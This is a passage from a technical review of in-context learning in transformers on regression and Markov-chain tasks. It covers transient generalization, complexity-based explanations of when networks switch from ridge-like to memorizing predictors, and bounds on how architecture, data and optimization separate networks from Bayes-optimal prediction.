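The region the training tasks cover also matters. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) trained networks on linear tasks drawn from a cap on a sphere and tested them on tasks from the opposite side. The networks predicted these well once the cap's angle, measured from its center to its edge, exceeded about 120 degrees, regardless of dimension.

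### What "non-Bayesian" means

Raventós and colleagues call in-context learning above the threshold non-Bayesian, which is accurate only relative to the prior over the finite list of training tasks. The network's gap to the Bayes-optimal predictor is clearly positive when the test tasks come from that list and near zero when they come from the Gaussian that produced it, so a paper that reports a gap has to specify which prior it used.

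The result does not contradict the proof that training favors the Bayes-optimal predictor, because these networks did not reach the minimum of the training loss.

A network whose predictions fall between those of the two predictors may be Bayesian for a third prior. Suppose this prior puts half its probability on the tasks 1 and −0.5 and spreads the other half as a standard Gaussian. For the example with input 1 and output 0.6, the output is about equally likely under the two halves, and the Bayes-optimal estimate is about 0.66. A network that gave this estimate would be exactly Bayesian for the combined prior, although it would match neither the memorizing estimate of 0.84 nor the ridge estimate of 0.48. Raventós and colleagues tested one such third prior, the blurred list, and their networks did better on new tasks than the predictor based on it. Aswadi and colleagues instead recovered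 a prior from the networks' predictions and found it moved from the finite list toward the Gaussian as $M$ grew from 1 to $2^{16}$.

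## Why does a model's prior change as training continues?

During training, the same network can first follow the generalizing predictor and later the memorizing one, which researchers call transient generalization. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) drew attention to it in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, where networks trained on a classification task first used the labels in the prompt and later recalled labels from training. Panwar and colleagues (2023) saw the effect in linear regression with $2^7$ to $2^{11}$ training tasks. Their networks reached ridge-level error on new tasks, but the error rose again as training continued.

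The memorizing predictor's lower training loss explains the end of this process but not the beginning.

### The detour through ridge regression

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied the detour in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. Their regression tasks had eight dimensions, 16 examples per sequence and noise variance 0.125. Their main network had two layers, a width of 512 and 2.65 million parameters, and trained for 150,000 steps on batches of 1,024 sequences without weight decay. They repeated the training with lists of 1 to $2^{15}$ tasks and with unlimited tasks, and recorded when each network's error on new tasks was lowest.

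| Training tasks | Step with the lowest error on new tasks | Behavior at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 | memorizing |
| 64 | 9,200 | memorizing |
| 128 | 14,700 | memorizing |
| 256 | 29,700 | between the two |
| 512 | 34,400 | ridge |
| 1,024 | 145,300 | ridge |

With 64 tasks, for example, the error on new tasks fell toward ridge's for 9,200 steps, then rose to the memorizing predictor's. With one to four tasks, the network memorized without this earlier phase.

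Raventós and colleagues found that the training time at which the model comes closest to ridge grows roughly as $M^{0.47}$ for up to $2^{10}$ tasks, so quadrupling the number of tasks roughly doubles the time. The model has therefore seen fewer training sequences per task at that point when there are more tasks. In the table, the time grows faster, about twelvefold between 16 and 256 tasks. The two growth rates are not directly comparable, because Carroll and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first 50,000 steps, so an early step changed the network less than a later one.

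Carroll and colleagues also looked for the detour with an analysis that did not take ridge or the memorizing predictor as inputs. They recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences from a task that all the lists shared, at 2,203 points in training, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these predictions varied most. The second direction separated ridge from the memorizing predictors, and the paths of networks trained on more tasks bent further toward ridge on their way to memorizing. The first two directions covered only 27.5 percent of the variation, and this kind of analysis can produce curved paths from random drift. Carroll and colleagues therefore trust the bend only because it coincides with the turn in the error on new tasks.

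### Four strategies on Markov chains

A network can change its strategy in more than one way. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on finite sets of Markov chains and identified four predictors. Two generalize. One predicts from how often each token has occurred in the prompt, and one from how often each token has followed the current token. The other two memorize the training chains, use the same two kinds of statistics to work out which chain produced the prompt, and predict with that chain's transition matrix.

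Memorizing has an advantage here because it needs less evidence. A ten-state chain has 90 free transition probabilities, which take many tokens to estimate, but identifying one chain from a list of 500 takes only about nine bits of information.

Gibson and colleagues saw the same four phases in their networks. Nearly every network first predicted from token frequencies. Networks below the lower threshold then began to memorize, at first identifying the chain from token frequencies and gradually shifting to transitions. Networks above that threshold switched abruptly to predicting from the prompt's transition frequencies, after a number of steps that did not depend on the number of chains.

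The two final strategies use different circuits, so the apparent change of prior in these networks is one circuit replacing another. To generalize, the network uses a two-layer matching circuit like the one Edelman and colleagues constructed. To memorize, it spreads the attention of its second layer over the whole sequence and builds a representation of the chain, from which it retrieves the transition probabilities.

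### A trade-off between loss and complexity

Carroll and colleagues base their explanation on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks. It describes Bayesian inference over a network's weights, not over tasks. Suppose a learner has seen $n$ training samples, and let $u$ be a setting of the weights that solves the problem reasonably well. The posterior probability of the region around $u$ is proportional to $Z_n(u)$, where

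$$-\log Z_n(u)\approx n\,\ell(u)+\lambda(u)\log n.$$

Here $\ell(u)$ is the average negative log-likelihood, and $\lambda(u)$ is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters, which gives the same kind of penalty that long-memory Markov chains receive in the mixture experiments. In a neural network, $\lambda$ is usually smaller because many changes to the weights leave the predictions unchanged.

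Let $\Delta\ell$ be how much lower the memorizing solution's loss is than ridge's, and $\Delta\lambda$ how much higher its complexity. The log odds in favor of memorizing are then

$$n\,\Delta\ell-\Delta\lambda\log n.$$

The first term grows faster than the second, so the odds can favor the simpler solution at first but must eventually favor the more complex one. For example, if $\Delta\lambda$ is 20 and $\Delta\ell$ is 0.01, the odds reverse after about 20,000 samples. If $\Delta\ell$ is 0.001 instead, they reverse after about 250,000.

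As the list of tasks grows, the loss advantage of memorizing shrinks and the complexity of memorizing should rise. These changes would produce the three observed patterns. With a short list, memorizing is both simpler and more accurate, so the network memorizes from the start. With a longer list, the network first behaves like ridge regression and then memorizes. With a very long list, training ends before the odds favor memorizing.

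To measure complexity, Carroll and colleagues let a network's weights wander randomly near their final values while a restoring force pulled them back, and recorded how much the loss rose:

$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\big(\text{average loss nearby}-\text{loss at the final weights}\big).$$

The factor $n\beta$, set to 30, also controls how strongly high loss limits the wandering. If the loss rises like a parabola in each of $k$ directions, this estimate equals $k/2$, and directions where the loss stays flat add almost nothing.

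The estimates partly support the explanation. Among networks that ended up memorizing, complexity rose with the number of tasks and passed that of the ridge-like networks at about the list length where the detour began. But their complexity stopped rising above 32 tasks, which Carroll and colleagues did not expect. They suspect that these networks only partly implement the memorizing predictor. The explanation also depends on the complexity of the memorizing solution for long lists, which nobody can measure on networks that never memorize.

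They acknowledge another gap in the explanation, which implies that every finite list of tasks should eventually lead to memorizing. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks stayed near ridge instead. They consider limited capacity, too little training, networks losing the ability to change late in training, and a real difference between gradient descent and Bayesian inference, but reach no conclusion.

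### A weighted average of two predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, by Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, turns a similar idea into a formula for the network's predictions. After $N$ training steps on $M$ tasks, the formula combines the memorizing and generalizing predictions as

$$\hat p=s\,p_{\text{mem}}+(1-s)\,p_{\text{gen}},\qquad s=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

$$\eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(M)-\log 2\,\big(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta}\big).$$

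The weight $s$ is the posterior probability of the memorizing predictor, given the training data. The first term of $\eta$ is the evidence in its favor, where $\Delta L$ is how much lower its average training loss is. The second term comes from a prior that favors simple predictors, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes a predictor. This length can't be computed exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing each predictor's code and stored data with four standard tools and using the smallest file size.

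They compute $\Delta L$ and $K$ directly and fit three parameters. The parameter $\gamma$ sets the scale of the evidence, $\alpha$ makes later training steps count for less than earlier ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly length counts against a predictor. Setting $\eta$ to zero gives the time of the switch:

$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(K_{\text{mem}}^{\beta}-K_{\text{gen}}^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L(M)}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

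If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the ratio in the brackets would make the switch happen four times later. The formula gives the time when the network is halfway between the two predictors, whereas Raventós and colleagues measured when it came closest to ridge. The time at which the network starts to leave ridge can therefore grow more slowly than the number of tasks, even if the time it needs to get halfway to memorizing grows faster.

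Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on three kinds of task:

- In linear regression, sequences came from 8, 12 or 16 dimensions.
- In the urn task, the balls came in 8, 12 or 16 types.
- In classification, the network labels a noisy item that also appears in the prompt. The generalizing predictor copies the label from the prompt, and the memorizing one recalls it from training.

Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks of width 64 for 100,000 steps on 4 to 4,096 tasks. For each combination of prompt length, dimension and network size, they did 11 training runs, which gave a grid of task counts and training times. They fitted the three parameters to 80 percent of each of the 72 grids and kept the rest for testing.

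| Task | Match with the network's predictions | Correlation between $s$ and the network's measured position between the two predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | $R^2$ of 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Classification | agreement of 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Urns | rank correlation of 0.97 | 0.99 |

Removing any of the three parameters made the formula clearly worse. By comparison, Park and colleagues, who describe networks as mixtures, fit a separate weight for every task count and training time, which would take more than 900 parameters for many of these grids.

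### Does the formula explain the switch?

A formula that fits 11 training runs with three parameters does more than summarize the data, particularly as the losses and file sizes come from the tasks themselves. But the held-out points lie on the same grid as the fitted ones, so predicting them is mostly interpolation. Forecasting a much later switch is harder. Wurgaft and colleagues tried this on urns, training for 2 million steps with 256 tasks and 10 million with 512. In both cases, the switch took longer than the formula predicted.

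Some networks trained at a constant learning rate also stalled partway between the two predictors, although the formula implies that they should finish the switch. Lowering the learning rate during training helped, but not reliably. One regression network followed the predicted curve with 500 warm-up steps but not with 5,000. In three classification grids, Wurgaft and colleagues had to multiply the size of the generalizing predictor's code by five to get a good fit.

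A more basic limitation is that the formula takes the two predictors as given. It explains when a network moves between them, assuming a preference for simplicity, but not why the simple solution is ridge regression instead of some other rule with a higher loss than memorizing.

Turnbull and Simon (2026) answer this question for a simpler learner and without fitting any curves. They study kernel regression, which predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between sequences and so cannot learn new features. As it sees more sequences, it learns the memorizing predictor piece by piece, starting with the simplest polynomials. It first predicts with the average training task. With $n$ examples in $d$ dimensions, it needs about $n^2d^2/2$ sequences for the next piece, which is 8,192 for 16 examples in eight dimensions. If the tasks average to zero and the inputs have variance $1/d$, its estimate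 of the weights is then

$$\hat w\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i.$$

On average, this recovers a share $n/(n+d+1)$ of the true weights, or 64 percent in the example, whether or not the task was in the training list. It approximates ridge regression, more closely as the prompt gets longer. The remaining pieces depend on finer statistics of the list, such as its skewness, which are zero for a Gaussian. Until a learner picks up these pieces, it cannot distinguish the list from the Gaussian that produced it. In this account, a model that generalizes is one that still underfits the memorizing predictor.

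They also trained networks with fixed random features. The error on new tasks fell below the memorizing predictor's after roughly $10^5$ to $10^6$ sequences and rose again after about $10^7$. Transient generalization therefore doesn't require competing circuits, although they may still produce it in transformers. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) gives related results for ten dimensions and prompts of 100 examples. With 10 tasks, the calculated training loss falls during training while the test loss rises, and with 100 tasks both fall.

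### Are these accounts rivals?

Wurgaft and colleagues note that the first two accounts have the same structure. Both describe a tradeoff between evidence, which grows with training, and a penalty for complexity.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Wurgaft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for memorizing | $n\,\Delta\ell$ | $\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\Delta L$ |
| Cost of memorizing | $\Delta\lambda\log n$ | fixed during training |
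| Measure of complexity | how much the loss rises when the weights change | compressed size of code and data |
| What it predicts | the order of events | the network's outputs |

They largely restate each other at this level, but their complexity measures can disagree. A file holding 128 random tasks is about four times as large as one holding 32, while the complexity that Carroll and colleagues measured hardly changed between 32 and 128 tasks. If their estimates are right, the later switch at 128 tasks must come mostly from the smaller loss advantage. If the networks had only partly memorized the tasks, the estimates are too low and the conflict may disappear.

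Turnbull and Simon ran a sharper test, in which a smaller fourth cumulant delayed or prevented memorization of 256 tasks. Their lists of tasks should take similar amounts of space to store. A symmetric list, where each task has a mirror image, would even take less space, so the network should memorize it sooner. Unless the loss advantage of memorizing also differed a lot between the lists, storage size is the wrong measure of how hard a list is for a transformer to memorize. Nobody has yet fitted the three-parameter formula to these runs.

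The accounts also disagree about very long training. In both trade-off accounts, the switch always happens, though later for longer lists. Gibson and colleagues instead found that the generalizing phase lasts for a time proportional to $(K^*-K)^{-2}$, where $K$ is the number of chains and $K^*$ is their upper threshold, so the phase grows without limit as $K$ approaches $K^*$.

Wurgaft and colleagues claim to refute a similar statement by Raventós and colleagues, that above the threshold more training only brings a network closer to ridge. In Wurgaft and colleagues' experiments, regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks got closer to ridge throughout training, but they got closer to the memorizing predictor even faster. Suppose the two predictors are 0.30 apart, and a network's distance from ridge falls from 0.12 to 0.10 while its distance from the memorizing predictor falls from 0.30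 to 0.22. The network is closer to ridge, but its relative position has moved from 20 to 30 percent of the way from ridge to the memorizing predictor, so both descriptions are correct. Raventós and colleagues also placed the threshold of a four-layer network with the same width at $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks, so the networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks were probably below it and do not test the claim.

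### Is the switch Bayesian at a higher level?

Wurgaft and colleagues argue that in-context learning above the threshold, which Raventós and colleagues called "non-Bayesian," is approximately Bayesian if the learner prefers simple predictors and uses its data inefficiently. A rough calculation for the regression task of Carroll and colleagues suggests that this argument depends heavily on those conditions. With 64 tasks, each training sequence favors the correct list over the Gaussian by about 14 nats (units of log-likelihood). Storing the list at 32 bits per number takes about 11,400 nats. An ideal learner that penalized the list by this full amount would therefore prefer it after about 800 sequences, less than one training batch. The actual network was still approaching ridge after 9.4 million sequences.

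The fitted parameters $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ absorb this difference, so the formula describes a learner that follows Bayes' theorem with heavily discounted evidence and a weakened prior. Almost any gradual switch between two predictors could be written as a posterior with suitable discounts. The formula is supported mainly by the fact that the same three values work for many task counts and training times, which would be just as useful if the formula weren't called Bayesian.

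Averaging two predictors also differs from having a prior that combines them. In the formula, $s$ depends on training but not on the prompt, while under the mixture rule the prompt would also change the weights. In the earlier example with training tasks 1 and −0.5 and noise variance 0.25, suppose the prompt has ten examples at input 1 with an average output of 0.6. The memorizing estimate is 1 and the ridge estimate is 0.585, so an equal average gives 0.79. A learner that started with half its belief on the list and half on the Gaussian would, after these ten examples, consider the Gaussian more than six times as likely as the list, and would estimate 0.64.

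A partly trained network may hold a combined prior that the prompt can update, or it may average two fixed answers. Only new tasks separate these possibilities clearly, because on training tasks the memorizing and ridge estimates both approach the true weights as the prompt grows. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula to sequences from training tasks and left new tasks to future work. Testing partly trained networks on long prompts from new tasks would show which possibility is correct.

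## How do model size, depth and training budget affect the gap to Bayes?

When a network trains on a finite list of tasks, its size affects how many tasks the list must contain before the network stops memorizing them. If every training sequence instead comes from a newly drawn task, the only target is the Bayes-optimal predictor for the task prior. Matching it exactly requires sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization, so any gap means that at least one of these is missing.

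Let $L$ be the expected loss and $f$ the trained network. Let $f_{\text{class}}$ be the best predictor that the architecture can express, and $f_{\text{data}}$ the expressible predictor with the lowest loss on the training sequences. The gap then splits into three parts:

$$L(f)-L(f_{\text{Bayes}})=\underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}})-L(f_{\text{Bayes}})}_{\text{architecture}}+\underbrace{L(f_{\text{data}})-L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{training data}}+\underbrace{L(f)-L(f_{\text{data}})}_{\text{optimizer}}.$$

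Of the three parts of the gap, only the third can be negative, because a network that stops short of the best fit to its training sequences may have fitted less of their noise. Most experiments measure only the sum of the three. Training for longer doesn't separate the last two parts, because each extra step usually also adds new sequences.

### What one attention layer can express

The architecture's part is easiest to calculate for the linear attention layer that Lu and colleagues analyzed, because it amounts to one step of gradient descent. Suppose a learner starts with all regression weights at zero and takes one gradient step to reduce its average squared error on the $n$ examples in the prompt. The gradient at zero is proportional to $-\frac1n\sum_i y_ix_i$, so the step gives

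$$\hat w=\Gamma\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,$$

where $\Gamma$ is the step size, in general a matrix. A linear attention layer computes the same prediction. It gives each example the score $x^\top\Gamma x_i$, multiplies the score by the output $y_i$, and averages over the examples. Wu and colleagues show that the two are equivalent when some of the layer's weights are fixed at zero.

Ridge regression also starts from the sum of the $y_ix_i$ but multiplies it by $(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1}$, which depends on the inputs in the prompt. The attention layer has to use the same $\Gamma$ for every prompt. For example, suppose a task has one weight, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25. One prompt has two examples, each with input 1 and output 1. Another has inputs 2 and 1 with outputs 0.75 and 0.5. The sum of the $y_ix_i$ is 2 for both prompts, so the attention layer estimates the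 same weight for both, which is 0.47 with the best $\Gamma$. Ridge estimates 0.89 for the first prompt and 0.38 for the second. The two methods agree only if $X^\top X$ is the same in every prompt, or approximately if the prompt is long enough for $X^\top X/n$ to be close to its average.

Wu and colleagues derive the best $\Gamma$ for Gaussian tasks. For standard Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions it is a single number, and the estimate has nearly the same form as the one that Turnbull and Simon's kernel learner reaches early in training:

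$$\hat w=\frac{1}{n+d+1+\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,x_i,$$

where $\lambda$ is the Bayes-optimal ridge penalty. If $X^\top X$ always equaled its average, $n$ times the identity, ridge would divide by $n+\lambda$. The extra $d+1$ shrinks the estimate further because $X^\top X$ varies from prompt to prompt and the layer can't correct for it.

The gap is easy to calculate for a setting used in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025), with five dimensions, 40 examples, a prior variance of 0.2 and a noise variance of 0.1. The best one-step predictor has an expected loss of about 0.240, compared with about 0.114 for ridge regression. Training cannot close this gap of about 0.125 because it comes entirely from the architecture.

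The gap can be larger if the prior mean is not zero. *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block* (2024) reports that attention alone then has an error that training cannot remove, and that adding a feed-forward layer removes it. If the prior mean is $\bar w$, the best starting point for a prediction at query $x$ is $\bar w\cdot x$. The attention layer has no such term that depends only on the query, because its prediction is always a weighted sum of outputs from the prompt. A feed-forward layer can supply one by acting directly on the query's token.

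For example, suppose a single weight has prior mean 3 and variance 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the prompt contains ten examples. The best gradient step from zero has an expected squared error of 1.68 beyond the noise, compared with 0.18 for the best step from 3. Longer prompts reduce both errors, but more training does not.

For some tasks, one attention layer is enough. *In-Context Denoising with One-Layer Transformers* (2025) is about tasks in which the network has to recover a clean vector from a noisy one. In a simple version, the prompt lists several clean vectors $x_i$ of equal length, and the query $\tilde x$ is a copy of one of them with Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The posterior mean is

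$$\sum_i \frac{e^{x_i\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{x_j\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2}}\,x_i,$$

which is exactly softmax attention with scores $x_i\cdot\tilde x/\sigma^2$. If the clean vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the noise variance is 0.5 and the query is (0.8, 0.2), both the posterior mean and the attention layer give (0.77, 0.23). The number of layers a network needs therefore depends on the form of the posterior mean as well as on the size of the task.

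### How many layers does ridge regression need?

More layers allow more gradient steps. Akyürek and colleagues proved in 2022 that a transformer can compute a gradient step on one example with a constant number of layers and a width proportional to $d$. Their construction for exact ridge regression starts from the inverse of $\lambda I$ and updates it for one example at a time. Each update takes a constant number of layers and a width proportional to $d^2$. A network that used separate layers for each update would need at least 40 layers for 40 examples, but their trained 16-layer network predicted well on prompts of that length, so it must have used a method that needs fewer layers.

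In 2023, Bai and colleagues gave the first explicit bound on how many layers are enough for a given accuracy. Their network uses attention with a ReLU function (which sets negative scores to zero) instead of the softmax, with at most three heads per layer. To bring the prediction within $\varepsilon$ of ridge regression, it needs about

$$2\kappa\log\frac{B}{\varepsilon}+1$$

layers, where $B$ bounds the size of the prediction. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $X^\top X/n$, after adding the penalty $\lambda/n$ to both. Each layer performs one gradient step, and each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining error, so the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the accuracy. For Gaussian tasks, they conclude that a number of layers proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ brings the expected loss within $\varepsilon$ of the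 Bayes-optimal loss, provided that the prompt isn't too short.

The constants can be large. With eight dimensions, 40 examples, a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, the eigenvalues of $X^\top X/n$ typically lie between about 0.3 and 2.1, so $\kappa$ is about 7. For an error of one percent of $B$, the formula gives 65 layers. With only eight examples, some eigenvalues are close to zero, and the formula gives about 900 layers. Ridge regression and least squares also differ most on these short prompts, so a network that runs plain gradient descent will have the most difficulty where the prior matters most.

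Trained networks with 12 or 16 layers come close to the exact predictor on such tasks, so the construction uses more depth than a trained network needs, as with Gaussian processes.

### Which algorithm does a network of a given depth resemble?

Akyürek and colleagues also trained networks with 1 to 16 layers, widths of 16 to 1,024 and 1 to 8 heads, and compared each network's predictions with those of standard algorithms on noise-free tasks. Single-layer networks came closest to one step of gradient descent, networks of two to four layers to ridge regression, and the deepest networks to least squares. With enough width and depth, the networks' predictions converged to the Bayesian ones.

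The ridge-like stage may occur because all these networks run a similar iterative method and deeper ones take more steps. Suppose $X^\top X/n$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0.2 and the step size is 0.4. In a direction with eigenvalue $s$, gradient descent recovers a fraction $1-(1-0.4s)^t$ of the least-squares weight after $t$ steps, while ridge regression recovers $s/(s+\lambda/n)$.

| Method | Fraction recovered, $s=2$ | Fraction recovered, $s=0.2$ |
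|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, 1 step | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Gradient descent, 5 steps | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Ridge, $\lambda/n=0.4$ | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Gradient descent, 50 steps | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Least squares | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Gradient descent that stops after a few steps resembles ridge regression because both recover the weights less fully in directions where the inputs vary little. The apparent change of algorithm could therefore be a single method stopped at different points. Comparing predictions with those of named algorithms can't settle this, because it only shows which algorithm is closest.

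### How much training data does a single layer need?

Wu and colleagues studied the effect of finite training data on the linear attention layer. Each of $T$ training tasks supplies one sequence of $n$ examples and a query, and stochastic gradient descent takes one step per task with a shrinking step size. The only trainable parameters are the $d^2$ entries of $\Gamma$. Starting from $\Gamma=0$, the expected excess loss over the best $\Gamma$ is bounded, up to a constant, by the sum of two terms. One is the error left over from the starting point, which decays exponentially during training. The other is

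$$\big(\psi^2\operatorname{tr}(H)+\sigma^2\big)\,\frac{D_{\text{eff}}}{T/\log T}.$$

Here $\psi^2$ is the prior variance of each weight, $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance, and $H$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ is roughly the number of entries of $\Gamma$, out of $d^2$, that have had time to change during training.

In the worst case, when the inputs vary equally in all directions, $D_{\text{eff}}$ reaches $d^2$ and the bound shrinks like $d^2/T$. If the variance falls quickly from one direction to the next, most entries of $\Gamma$ hardly affect the loss, and $D_{\text{eff}}$ can be much smaller. For variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the bound is proportional to $(n^2+\log^2T)/T$, ignoring the logarithm in the denominator, and does not depend on the dimension. Bai and colleagues derived a bound for their own transformers that grows with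 the number of parameters.

The experiments used a 100-dimensional layer, 200 examples per prompt and a noise variance of 1. As the number of tasks rose from 10 to 100,000, the layer's error fell toward that of ridge regression. With 100,000 tasks, the error was nearly the same for any dimension between 10 and 100. These runs support the general trend more than the formula, because for rapidly falling variances the formula assumes that $T/\log T$ is much larger than $n^3$, which is 8 million for 200 examples.

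Wu and colleagues also trained a three-layer softmax transformer in 20 dimensions, using 64 sequences per task. Its error approached that of ridge regression as the number of tasks grew. This is an easy test because the $i$-th input had variance $1/i^4$, so the first input alone accounted for 92 percent of the variance of the noise-free outputs.

### Prompts longer or shorter than those in training

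The best $\Gamma$ depends on the prompt length, so a layer trained at one length has the wrong step size at others. In the five-dimensional setting above, training on prompts of 40 examples gives a step size of 0.86, but the best step size for five examples is 0.43. On prompts of five examples, the larger step gives an expected error of 0.98 beyond the noise, barely better than the error of 1 from always predicting zero. The best one-step predictor has an error of 0.57.

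Wu and colleagues quantify this for test prompts of $n'$ examples, with $n'$ well below the training length $n$. If the $i$-th input has variance $i^{-a}$, with $a>1$, the layer's error beyond the noise is about $(n/n')^{1/a}$ times that of ridge regression, up to constants. When the two lengths are similar, the layer's error matches ridge's up to constants, assuming the variance of the noise-free output is at most comparable to the noise variance. In the five-dimensional setting, the noise-free output variance is ten times the noise variance, which is why the layer's loss was more than twice ridge's. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.1, the layer's loss would be only about 8 percent higher than ridge's.

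Error can also rise when test prompts are longer than the training prompts, as it did for linear attention that He et al. trained on prompts of 40 examples. Their layer divides the sum over examples by 40 regardless of prompt length, so with 100 examples it would on average estimate weights more than twice as large as the true ones. Softmax attention doesn't have this problem because its attention weights always sum to one, and in the same test the error of softmax networks kept falling as prompts grew to 100 examples. Most other experiments train on every prompt length up to a maximum, which avoids the failure on short prompts.

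### A bound for more general tasks

Wakayama and Suzuki prove a bound on the gap to Bayes that covers nonlinear functions and mixtures of task families. They assume uniform attention, which means that the network gives every example the same weight. A feed-forward network turns each example into a list of $m$ features, the attention layer averages these lists, and a second feed-forward network combines the average with the query to make the prediction. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the expected gap is at most

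$$m^{-2\alpha/d_{\text{eff}}}+\frac{m}{pN}+\frac1N.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training prompts, each with its own task, and $p$ is their length. The dimension of one example, $d_{\text{eff}}$, is the number of input coordinates plus one for the output. The exponent $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, describes how smoothly the Bayes-optimal prediction changes when the examples and the query change slightly.

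The first term is the part of the gap due to the architecture, and it shrinks as the network gets more features. The other two come from finite training data. The term $m/(pN)$ shrinks with the total number of examples, because every example helps to fit the features. The term $1/N$ shrinks only with the number of prompts, because extra examples from one task give little information about other tasks. There is no term for optimization error, because the theorem assumes that training finds the lowest possible loss on the training data.

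With the best choice of $m$, the first two terms shrink like $(pN)^{-2\alpha/(d_{\text{eff}}+2\alpha)}$. For eight input dimensions and $\alpha=1$, the exponent is $-2/11$, so halving these terms takes about 45 times as much data. For 20 dimensions, it takes almost 3,000 times as much. The bound covers every sufficiently smooth predictor, so it is probably far too pessimistic for a simple one such as ridge regression.

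Uniform attention is a natural choice when the order of the examples doesn't matter, but it cannot handle tasks where order carries information, such as Markov chains. Averaging also loses the number of examples. Three ones and a zero have the same average as six ones and two zeros, but under a uniform prior on a coin's bias, the Bayes-optimal probabilities that the next flip is a one are 4/6 and 7/10.

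Wakayama and Suzuki tested the theory on a GPT-2 network trained on a mixture of linear and nonlinear regression tasks, where the exact Bayes-optimal prediction can be calculated. The gap generally shrank with more training prompts ($N$) and with longer prompts ($p$). The formula $a+b(pN)^{-\beta}+c/N$, fitted to the measured gaps, explained 91 percent of the variation, while formulas that used only $N$ or only $p$ explained 3 and 2 percent. The combined formula has four free parameters and the others have three, so the comparison shows that both quantities matter but is weak evidence about the exponents. They present the results as support for the general trend and don't claim that the bound is tight.

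### What training finds with softmax attention

He and colleagues trained single layers of softmax attention in the five-dimensional setting for 500,000 steps on batches of 256 sequences, starting from random weights. In every trained network, each head ended up with just two important numbers, $\omega$ and $\mu$. Such a head predicts

$$\mu\,\frac{\sum_i y_i\,e^{\omega\,x_i\cdot x}}{\sum_i e^{\omega\,x_i\cdot x}},$$

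a weighted average of the outputs that favors examples whose inputs resemble the query (if $\omega$ is positive), multiplied by $\mu$.

With two heads, training produced a pair of opposites, with $\omega$ near 0.127 and $\mu$ near 3.50 in one head and the same values with minus signs in the other. Since $\omega$ is small, $e^{\omega x_i\cdot x}$ is close to $1+\omega\,x_i\cdot x$. The constant parts of the two heads cancel, which leaves

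$$\hat y\approx 2\mu\omega\cdot\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,(x_i-\bar x)\cdot x,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average input in the prompt. This is one gradient step from zero on inputs with their average subtracted, which He and colleagues call debiased gradient descent. The learned step size, $2\mu\omega$, was 0.887, and their theory gives 0.879 as the best value.

In theory, the loss is lowest when $\omega$ shrinks to zero and $\mu$ grows to keep their product constant, but training stopped at a small positive $\omega$. He and colleagues attribute this to a long, nearly flat valley in the loss. Stopping there hardly affects the predictions. For plain one-step gradient descent, using a step size of 0.887 instead of the optimal 0.860 raises the expected loss by less than 0.001. The part of the gap due to the architecture is more than 100 times larger.

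Networks with more than two heads learned almost the same predictor and had almost the same error. In a four-head network, two heads shared the negative role, one was positive, and one did nothing. Adding heads to a single layer therefore doesn't bring it closer to ridge regression. He and colleagues describe the trained layer as nearly Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. In this setting, their theoretical limit on the factor is about 2.1, close to the ratio of the best one-step predictor's loss to ridge regression's. The limit grows as the noise shrinks, and is about 12 when the noise variance is 0.01.

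The part of the gap due to the optimizer can be much larger in deeper networks or on harder priors. For example, one network learned a mixture of dense and sparse tasks only after extra training.

### Is gradient descent an affordable approximation to Bayes?

Panwar and colleagues suggested that shallow networks resemble gradient descent because it is the best approximation to the Bayes-optimal predictor that they can express. A network's excess squared loss is its mean squared distance from the Bayes-optimal predictions, so if training succeeds, a network that can't express those predictions will end up with the closest predictor it can express.

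The analysis of linear attention confirms this for the simplest case. The best $\Gamma$ is unique and corresponds to one gradient step. The size of that step depends on the noise and the prior variance through $\lambda$, so the step already contains information about the prior. As hypothesized, networks also approach the Bayes-optimal predictor as depth increases.

The best approximation an architecture can implement isn't always gradient descent. In a network with a single softmax head, He and colleagues found $\omega$ near 0.52 and $\mu$ near 1.42. This $\omega$ is large enough that the attention weights are far from linear in $x_i\cdot x$, and there is no second head of opposite sign to cancel their constant part. The network instead does kernel regression, predicting a weighted average of the outputs of nearby examples, and has a higher error than networks with two or more heads. The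 task and the prior are the same, so the difference comes from the architecture.

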